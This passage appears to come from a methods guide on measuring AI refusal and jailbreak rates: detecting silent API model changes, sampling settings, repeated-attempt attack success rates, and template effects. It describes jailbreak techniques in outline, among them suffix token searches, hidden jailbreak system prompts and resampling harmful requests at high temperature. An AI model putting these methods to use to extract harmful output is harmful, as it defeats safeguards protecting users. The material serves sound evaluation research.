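The local copy then scores every response. At each token, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely and finds the position of the one the response used. The score is the average of the logarithms of these positions, so a response with many unlikely tokens gets a high score. The tester then calculates the percentile of the API response's score among the scores of the 100 local responses.

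If both systems are the same, the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are. If the API's model produces more likely words than the reference does, its percentiles will cluster near 0.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sent a growing share of requests, from none to all, to an altered model. Averaged over that range, the detection rate was 0.86 to 0.90 when the altered model had a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak it, 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits, and 0.05 to 0.13 for those compressed to 8 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass.

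The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and treat it differently. The scoring is also less sensitive to trivial formatting. One host left out the space at the start of each response, and model equality testing then detected a difference every time. With the space restored, its detection rate fell to 21%. Anyone who compares raw text should therefore read some of the responses before concluding that the model has changed.

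The test requires the model's weights, so it can check an open-weight model on someone else's servers but not GPT-6 or Claude.

### Log-probability tracking

Frequent monitoring can be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper proposes a method that needs only one letter of input and one token of output.

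It relies on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return them for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token and saves the values. They fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request and takes an average for each token. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the earlier average for token *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>* the later one and *n* the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is:

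$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i-b_i\right|$$

Shuffling the requests between the two dates shows how large S could be by chance, as in model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of slightly altered models to compare the methods. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Over the whole benchmark it scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are compatible with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, because the benchmark includes much smaller changes. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and alters the weights far less. The same team designed both log-probability tracking and the benchmark. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to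 the largest hosted models.

They also queried 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

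The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The method also examines only the first token, so it would miss a change that affects only the later part of a response, such as a stricter limit on length.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that does not need log-probabilities. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely next token. For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the others, so a small change in the weights makes no visible difference. For some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost tied. Tiny numerical variations on the server then determine which one appears, so the same prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. A small change in the weights can break the tie, so that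 only one of them appears.

The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps five that gave more than one answer, then collects 50 responses to each as a reference. In every later check, the tester collects three responses per prompt and compares the mix of first tokens with the reference. The method scored 0.9 on an extended version of the team's benchmark and 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

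In a live trial, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. There is independent evidence for one of these changes, because the host, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would go to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

In a larger survey of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token the model wrote.

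### What harmless prompts cannot detect

The table compares the methods. The yearly costs are the two Chauvin teams' estimates for hourly checks at the price of GPT-4.1.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel set | Text responses | Every prompt, plus judging, at each check | Several percentage points with 200 prompts | Topics and languages outside the set |
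| Model equality testing | Text responses and a saved or local reference | 250 requests per check; $146 a year | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Small changes in precision; formatting can cause false alarms |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text responses and the published weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses per check | First pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | Closed models; most 8-bit compression |
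| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning | Changes after the first token; many LoRA updates |
| Border inputs | First output token at temperature 0 | $2.20 a year | One step of fine-tuning, though less reliably | Hidden reasoning; endpoints without near-ties |

The last four methods have a more serious weakness for refusal research. Their test prompts were Wikipedia fragments, ordinary conversations, the letter "x" and very short strings. If a provider tightened a filter that blocks only requests about weapons, the letter "x" would still pass through, so the most sensitive test in the table would detect no change even though the refusal rate had risen.

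These methods are much better at detecting changes to the weights than changes to the filters. Fine-tuning for one purpose usually affects responses on other subjects, as Gao and colleagues found with their code data. If a tester sees no change on harmless prompts, that is some evidence that the weights stayed the same, but almost none that the filters did.

One remedy is to apply an equality test to harmful prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with two sets of harmful requests when checking unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that a pass applies only to the prompts tested. Such a test can also flag a change in refusal wording even when the refusal rate is the same, so the tester still has to judge the responses.

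Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect with any method. The border-input paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, a check of 15 requests would encounter the fault only two or three times on average.

A practical schedule is to run a cheap test every hour or day and a sentinel set every week, with an extra sentinel run whenever the cheap test flags a possible change. The cheap test helps date a change in the weights, and the sentinel set shows whether refusals changed. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` cannot replace the cheap test because its values change too often.

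### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 harmful sentinel prompts before and after a two-week study, collecting one response to each prompt each time. The model complies with 20 the first time and 36 the second. These figures are invented.

The simplest comparison ignores the fact that the prompts were the same. The compliance rates are 10% and 18%, or 14% when pooled, which gives:

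$$z=\frac{0.18-0.10}{\sqrt{0.14\times0.86\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}\approx2.3$$

If the system had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in 50.

The prompt-by-prompt results contain more information:

| | Complied after | Refused after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied before | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Refused before | 22 | 158 | 180 |
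| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

As in the earlier example of two laboratories, only the prompts whose result changed matter. Of these 28, 22 moved towards compliance and 6 towards refusal. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(22-6)^2}{22+6}\approx9.1$$

A value this large would occur by chance about one time in 400. The paired test gives stronger evidence from the same responses because it removes the stable differences between easy and difficult prompts.

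The tester can now be fairly confident that something changed, but cannot tell when from only two runs. With daily sentinel runs, the tester could look for the date of the change and report the main results from before and after it separately. Without daily runs, the safest course is to repeat the study over a shorter period. If that isn't possible, the tester should state in the paper that the refusal rate may cover more than one system.

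### Repeated checks and false alarms

The example involved one planned comparison, but a tester who runs the same test every week has many more chances of a false alarm. At the 5% level, an unchanged system passes each test with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, it passes all 26 tests in half a year with probability 0.95<sup>26</sup>, or about 0.26, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 74%.

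Tests that share a baseline are not fully independent. This somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but an unrepresentative baseline can cause several in a row. Collecting several baseline responses per prompt reduces this risk, although the tester then needs a test that compares rates for each prompt instead of single labels.

The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 26 weekly checks, each result needs a probability of at most 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts. The result in the example, with a probability of about 0.0025, would just miss this threshold if it came from one of 26 weekly checks. With 28 changed prompts, the split would have to be at least 23 to 5, a net change of nine percentage points.

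A tester who needs to detect smaller changes can keep the 5% level and, when a run shows a significant difference, repeat the whole set the same day. The tester reports a change only if the second run is also significant at the 5% level in the same direction. If the two runs were independent, the chance of a false report over 26 weeks would be about 3%. The real figure is higher because both runs are compared with the same baseline, so this approach also needs a good baseline.

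Both rules can miss slow drift, in which no single week stands out. A CUSUM chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as an alternative for log-probability tracking, adds up the weekly deviations from the expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The tester should fix the rule and its threshold before the first check, because it is too easy afterward to choose the threshold that gives the more convenient result.

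The model may have changed somewhat even if a series raises no alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of the 200 prompts moved towards compliance and 10 towards refusal. The estimated net change is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 percentage points in each direction. Publishing that interval is more useful than writing that the model did not drift.

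## Setting, recording and repeating the sampling

Even if a served system never changes, its answers to the same prompt can vary. How much they vary depends on the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token. Testers have to choose these settings, record them, and decide how many responses to collect for each prompt.

### What the settings do

To write each token, a language model first gives every possible next token a score. The temperature, T, controls how the software turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is:

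$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

In an invented example, only two tokens could plausibly open the response, one beginning a refusal and the other an answer, and the refusing token's score is higher by 2. The model starts to answer 27% of the time at temperature 2, 12% at temperature 1, 2% at temperature 0.5 and never at temperature 0. If the answering token's score were higher by 2 instead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would raise the share of answers from 88% to 100%. Lowering the temperature can therefore make refusals more frequent on some prompts and less frequent on others, so the refusal rate over a whole list may rise, fall or hardly change.

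Before the draw, top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. At temperature 1, the refusing token in the example has a probability of 88%. A top-p of 0.95 keeps both tokens, but a top-p of 0.85 keeps only the refusing token, so a request that succeeded about one time in eight never succeeds.

The seed starts the random draws. It does not bias the output towards refusals or answers, but each seed gives only one sample of what the model might write.

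The maximum length cuts the response off after a set number of tokens. Some responses open with a warning and then comply, so a short limit can make a successful attack look like a refusal. Beyer and colleagues note that response length affects the attack success rate and that researchers have no common standard for it. They recommend judging the full response, up to where the model ends its turn, because that is what a user would read.

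Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning might help a model recognise a harmful request in disguise, or might lead it to a harmless reading of a request it would otherwise refuse, so testers have to measure the effect for each model. Reasoning often counts towards the maximum output length, so a limit that was long enough for an older model can leave a newer one with no room for its answer. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to trace faults through chains of AI agents. In a pilot with a 4,000-token limit, one response in six hit the limit and contained nothing usable, so Arslan raised it to 6,000.

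| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | The value sent, or the fact that the request contained none |
| Seed | Every seed used, and whether the API accepts one |
| Maximum length | The limit, whether it includes reasoning, and the share of responses that reached it |
| Reasoning effort | The level or token allowance requested, and the number of reasoning tokens used if the API reports it |
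| Responses per prompt | The number collected, and the rule for combining their labels |

### Models that do not accept a temperature

Testers cannot set the temperature on some current models. Arslan found that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the parameter and that GPT-5 did not accept it on the endpoint used. The paper's settings table therefore lists a temperature for the older models and "provider default" for these two.

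That entry is accurate but of little use to a later team, because the provider may since have changed the default. The tester should also record the endpoint, the date, the error message and any default stated in the documentation. The tester should not write "temperature 1" merely because that was the usual default for earlier models. The tester should also inspect the request as sent, since some client software silently drops parameters that a model does not accept.

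A protocol that specifies temperature 0 can't be repeated on a model that doesn't accept that setting. If a paper compares an older model at temperature 0 with a newer one at its default, part of the difference in their results may come from the settings. Running the older model again at its own default helps separate the effect of the settings from that of the model.

### Why temperature 0 still gives varying answers

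At temperature 0 the software draws nothing at random, but the same prompt still often gets different answers because of how computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the computer adds first. A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics processor splits among many parallel units. The split, and therefore the order of addition, can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together.

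Hosting companies usually process requests from several customers in one batch, so other customers' traffic can affect rounding and change the last digits of a tester's token scores. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied, as with borderline inputs, it can change which one ranks first and therefore everything the model writes afterwards. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because it repeats the random draws but does not control rounding.

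Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. They avoided harmful prompts to comply with the provider's terms of service, so their result concerns wording, not refusals.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured refusals directly by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Each model gave 20 responses per prompt, for 70,080 in total. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels under different seeds. One Llama model gave identical text across the seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and one Qwen model did so for 17.6%.

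Larsen suspects that rounding and batching cause the variation but did not test either. The judge probably contributes to it too. When the Llama responses were identical, their labels differed in only 0.2% of cases, which Larsen takes as proof that the variation comes from the model. But a judge that is consistent on identical text may still label a borderline answer differently after a trivial rewording.

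A tester who runs the model locally can remove much of this variation. Engineers have written somewhat slower arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Larsen ran the experiment without the deterministic settings in standard software libraries but suggests using them in a follow-up. The provider of a hosted model controls all of this, so the tester can only measure the variation, for example by sending 20 of the study's prompts ten times each and publishing the share of identical responses and identical labels.

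Even perfect repeatability would have limited value for a safety test, because everyone could get the same response and it could still be unusual for the model.

### How often the decision changes

Larsen also compared each prompt's labels across the five seeds at a fixed temperature. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
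|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Over all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. This range depends on Larsen's use of three labels: refusal, partial answer and compliance. A change from a refusal to a hedged answer counts as much as a change to full compliance. Many benchmarks use only two labels. The average share falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

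The unstable prompts were also concentrated in a few subjects. In one model, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material had less than 80% agreement among their 20 responses, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. The model would have looked much more stable on a list with fewer copyright prompts.

Larsen then checked how often a single response matched the majority label of all 20. It did for 92.4% of prompts, while three responses matched for 95.0% and ten for 97.8%. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. That matters when checking whether the model refuses one specific request, but much less when measuring a refusal rate over the whole list. If a model refuses a certain prompt 70% of the time, one response counts as either 0 or 1, but on average it contributes the correct 0.7. Errors on individual prompts therefore largely cancel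 out in the total.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and more repeats. The study sent 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to four models. An initial test at temperature 0 collected three responses per prompt. The main test collected 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

In the initial test, Google's small Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma 3N failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%. Broadwater argues that testing with few responses had hidden the difference.

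Extra responses can't fully explain this, because they make an average more precise but should not move it in one direction. The initial score gave half credit to responses that avoided the request without clearly refusing. With the same half credit, the labels from the larger test give about 0.88 for Gemma 3N and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, and the gap between 0.978 and 0.88 is too large for chance, so something else must have differed. The comparison between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful responses count, eleven times if evasive ones count too, and two and a half times if gibberish is added.

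The share of prompts with no failures fell for every model in the larger test. This was bound to happen because a prompt with 100 responses has more chances to fail than one with three.

The evidence on temperature is mixed, as the two-token example would suggest. Broadwater found little change in the failure rates of three models when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, but GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3%. At temperature 0, 6% of that model's responses were gibberish and counted as failures, so the fall may be partly due to more coherent writing at 0.8. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks against five open-weight models and changed the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1. The ASR changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

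They conclude that papers need not report the tested model's temperature. This goes too far, because a shift of 18 points is enough to make a replication look like a failure, even if the same attack still comes first. Their paper also gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If 10 is correct, each prompt is worth 10 points and the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect. They found that the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when a success had to pass ten checks in a row, but that drop came entirely from randomness in the judge.

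### What the attempt budget does to the score

It is tempting to put a published ASR into the formula for at least one success in K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, to find out what a more patient attacker would achieve. The result can be badly wrong, because the formula gives every request the same chance of success, p. The correct calculation uses a separate probability, p<sub>i</sub>, for each of the n requests:

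$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Two hypothetical systems each have an ASR of 2% on a single attempt. In system A, every request has a 2% chance of success. In system B, one request in ten has a 20% chance and the other nine never succeed.

| Attempts per request (invented figures) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
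| 50 | 64% | 10% |

Reporting only the single-attempt score hides the difference between these systems. A persistent attacker would get through on almost two thirds of requests to A and a tenth of those to B. For a given average, the score over K attempts is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed, so putting the average into the simple formula gives an upper limit on that score.

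Real systems probably resemble B more than A. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response. For half of them, an attacker would need an average of two queries or fewer to get the first compliant response.

If a laboratory has kept a label for every response, it can calculate the score for any smaller budget without new queries. Suppose c of the m responses to a request succeeded. The chance that K responses picked at random from those m include at least one success is:

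$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{m}{K}$$

With 3 successes in 50 responses, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in a budget of 10 attempts is 49.6%. Averaging this estimate over all requests makes two studies with different budgets comparable. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it fails for attacks that use each refusal to write the next prompt. Broadwater warns that even simple repeats may be correlated if they pass through the same servers at the same time. Spreading the repeats of each prompt over the whole run reduces that risk.

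A paper should report the attempts made while searching for a jailbreak separately from those in the final test. One attack that Monteuuis and colleagues ran could try up to 10,000 variants of a request before settling on one, and a final test with a single response would not show this. They also propose a stricter rule, under which a jailbreak counts only if it succeeds in all k tries. For a prompt that works half the time, five tries give a 97% chance of at least one success but only a 3% chance of five. The first figure is relevant to a provider worried about determined attackers, and the second to someone who wants to know whether a jailbreak is dependable.

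Each extra attempt also adds a chance that the judge will mislabel a harmless response as a success, so part of the rise in measured success rate with the number of attempts, K, may be judge error.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

The attempt budget can even make one sampling setting appear to reduce a model's safety. For each of two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. When one success in 49 responses counted as a successful attack, the ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero, and a small chance is often enough to produce a success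 in 49 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the unmodified request. An earlier comparison had allowed each attack about 50 responses per request but had given the unmodified requests only one. When they sent the unmodified requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each at temperature 2, they reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 83%. The best attack in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, though the two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Anyone who proposes a new attack that uses K responses per request should still show that it succeeds more often than sending the unmodified request K times.

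More generally, they set out two conditions under which a comparison of ASRs is meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two scores estimate quantities worth comparing. Each score estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, the requests the test is meant to represent, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, a comparison that would be uninformative at any sample size.

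The second condition, measurement validity, is that each score accurately measures what it is meant to measure. The requests must really be harmful, and the judge must recognise success equally well in both systems. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of responses correctly for each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge's errors are mostly missed successes in the first system and mostly failures counted as successes in the second, which a confidence interval would not reveal.

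A reader comparing two papers can check whether both used the same request list, definition of success, sampling settings and number of attempts. If only the number of attempts differs, recalculating both scores for the smaller number may be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a different fix for the comparison in which one attack was scored on 392 responses and its rival on one. The rival had produced 500 versions of each prompt during its search, so a fairer test would have counted it as successful on a prompt if any of 392 of those versions succeeded.

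### Greedy decoding or sampling as deployed

Most jailbreak research uses greedy decoding, according to Beyer and colleagues. It takes little compute, because one response per prompt seems enough, and it is less noisy than sampling. In Larsen's data, one response matched the majority of five 97.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the response was one of the five, but the difference is plausible. Greedy decoding also makes a new result easier to compare with older papers.

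Beyer and colleagues object that chatbot users do not normally receive greedy responses. A request with a 30% chance of success under sampling might never succeed under greedy decoding, yet thousands of users sending it would get many harmful answers. They cite work showing that greedy tests make models look safer than they are. An attack tuned against greedy responses may also be less reliable against a real product. A tester cannot reduce the noise by collecting more greedy responses, because most will be copies of the first.

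Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the danger, since a request that succeeds in 60% of sampled responses might succeed every time. The nearly flat single-response scores in the Llama 2 experiment suggest that such errors can balance out over a whole list of requests, so the greedy average may be close to the sampled one. But a greedy test reveals almost nothing about what happens after 50 attempts, because it misses all the requests with a small chance of success.

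For a claim about a product, the main result should come from the settings its users get, with several responses per prompt. Greedy decoding is still useful for quick checks during development and as an additional result for comparison with earlier studies. If a model does not accept a temperature setting, researchers have to use the provider's.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A tester who can collect 1,000 responses could send 1,000 prompts once each or 50 prompts 20 times each. The better choice depends on where the variation comes from.

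Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model refuses prompt *i*. These probabilities differ between prompts, and σ<sub>B</sub>² is their variance. Within a prompt, a single response varies with variance p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), and σ<sub>W</sub>² is the average of that over all prompts. With m independent responses, a prompt's average has a total variance of σ<sub>B</sub>² + σ<sub>W</sub>²/m. Averaging over n prompts chosen at random divides this by n:

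$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. If the total number of responses, nm, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so the tester gets the most precise overall rate by sending as many different prompts as possible, once each.

The table uses invented values of 0.10 for σ<sub>B</sub>² and 0.06 for σ<sub>W</sub>², which are consistent with a refusal rate of 80%. The middle column applies to claims about requests of this kind in general, and the last column to claims about the exact list of requests used.

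| 1,000 responses (invented figures) | Standard error, requests of this kind | Standard error, this exact list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 responses each | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 3.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 prompts, 20 responses each | 4.5 points | 0.8 points |

The last column applies to a replication that reuses the original prompts. The choice of prompts then adds no error, so the first term of the formula disappears and extra responses reduce the standard error as much as extra prompts would. A laboratory replicating a published rate on a fixed list of 200 prompts can cut its standard error from 1.7 points to 0.8 by collecting five responses to each prompt instead of one.

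Differences between prompts can outweigh the effect of sampling settings. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N failed 5.5% of the time on Broadwater's calibration prompts and 19.5% of the time on the main test prompts. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 on the calibration prompts increased the failure rate by only two percentage points.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 responses as independent. With five responses to each of 200 prompts, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points when the correct figure for requests in general is 2.4. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals from the number of prompt-and-seed pairs, which makes them too narrow for any claim beyond the prompts they used. Broadwater's temperature comparison avoids this by resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, to estimate uncertainty.

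Sending each prompt once stops being the best plan when new prompts are expensive. A person may have to write them, or an attack may have to run for hours on each. If preparing a prompt costs C times as much as one response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is:

$$m^*=\sqrt{C\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

With the invented variances above and C = 20, this comes to about 3.5, so three or four responses per prompt would be sensible. A small pilot can supply the variances. If the pilot collects m responses per prompt and s<sub>i</sub> is the observed share of refusals for prompt i, then the average of s<sub>i</sub>(1 − s<sub>i</sub>) over the prompts, multiplied by m/(m − 1), estimates σ<sub>W</sub>². Subtracting that estimate from r(1 − r), where r is the overall refusal rate, gives an approximate σ<sub>B</sub>².

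The formula is for an average rate. To measure an ASR over K attempts, the tester needs at least K responses per request. A claim about a single prompt also requires many responses. If three responses to a harmful prompt are all refusals, the true chance of compliance could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If 100 responses are all refusals, the upper limit is 3%. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt, which is a reasonable starting point for the few prompts that matter most.

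## Recording the prompts, templates and software around the model

Two laboratories can test the same weights with the same sampling settings and still give the model different input. A benchmark stores each request as a short text, but several programs add more text around it before the model receives the result as tokens. Testers write little of the added text themselves, which may be why papers often leave it out.

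### From a benchmark item to tokens

The evaluation program first puts the request into a list of messages, usually after a system prompt. If the tester does not supply a system prompt, the software may insert a default one or send none. If the model can use tools, the program adds a description of each. The chat template then turns the list into a single string, with control tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same request produces a different string on another day.

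Next, the tokenizer converts the string into numbers called token IDs. If there are more than the software allows, it removes some from either the beginning, where the system prompt usually is, or the end, where the request is, depending on the settings.

| Layer | What can differ without an error message | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It is missing, or comes from a library's default | The full text, and who supplied it |
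| Chat template | The library's version differs from the developer's | The template file, its hash and any inserted values, such as the date |
| Whitespace and control tokens | A token is missing, doubled or misplaced | The token IDs |
| Truncation | The software drops part of a long prompt | The token count before and after, and which end it cut |
| Tools | Descriptions and results add text | Every definition, call and result |
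| Agent scaffold | Each call to the model has its own prompt | The scaffold's code version, and the prompt and response of every call |

The safest record is the fully rendered prompt (the final string with its control tokens) together with the token IDs, because it includes the effects of defaults the tester did not know about. Testers who run a model on their own machine can save both just before the model runs. The provider of a hosted model applies the template on its own servers, so the best available substitute is the complete request as it left the tester's machine, which will not include any text the provider adds.

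### One attack in six set-ups

Beyer and colleagues measured scores from 47% to 85% when they ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six set-ups. The attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, searching for one that makes the model likely to open its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. They used the first 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and counted a request as a success if any response during the search passed the judge.

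| Template | Filter on the attack's tokens | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Software library's default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | From a widely used public implementation | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A competent researcher might use any of the six set-ups. The 30-point fall without a system message is far too large to be due to chance. It also made the model look safer, so a tester who left the message out by mistake could have reported that the model was robust. Beyer and colleagues do not explain the direction of the effect, which might differ for another model.

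The evidence for the other differences is weaker. With 100 requests per set-up, a gap of up to about 11 points between two independent samples could be due to chance. The gap between 71% and 85% is larger than that, but it is the largest of the ten possible comparisons among the five set-ups with a system message. All the set-ups used the same requests, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might show whether these differences are real.

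The token filter is needed because the attack works directly on token IDs and can produce sequences that no user could type. A sequence might contain a control token, or two adjacent tokens that the tokenizer would merge into one when reading them as text. Such an attack can succeed in the laboratory but be impossible to send to a real chatbot. The public implementation checks for this by converting the attack's tokens to text and back, but it misses merges at the boundary between the attack and the rest of the prompt. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing the attack as a text string throughout, exactly as a user would submit it.

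### The invisible space

In another experiment, Beyer and colleagues changed how they handled a single token. Llama 2 starts every response with a token that stands for a space. The tokenizer does not add this token to the attack's target phrase, even with the correct template, so the researcher has to insert it by hand.

If the researcher forgets the space, the attack tries to make the model produce the first word of the phrase where it would normally write a space. The search then has to move probability away from the space token, which is much harder than replacing one ordinary word with another. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it. The paper calls this a 28% reduction, but the drop is 28 percentage points, or 31% of the original rate.

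The mistake produces no error message. Software usually strips the space when it converts tokens to text, so the logs of a correct run and a faulty one can look the same. Researchers can detect the mistake by saving the token IDs or, as Beyer and colleagues advise, comparing them with the target phrase.

### Agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is software that calls a model several times to complete one task, often with tools or with different instructions for each call. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores from direct calls still hold inside scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the main study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

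Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, received 2,617 test items in four configurations:

- **Direct:** a single call.
- **ReAct:** a loop in which the model could reason and use three simple tools.
- **Multi-agent:** a second call criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise.
- **Map-reduce:** one call split the question into parts, separate "worker" calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

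The items came from benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. There were 62,808 observations, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of them.

With direct calls, 75.9% of responses counted as safe. ReAct and multi-agent setups each lowered that by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. On the refusal items, map-reduce could reduce refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, and Llama 4's refusals of harmful ones fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

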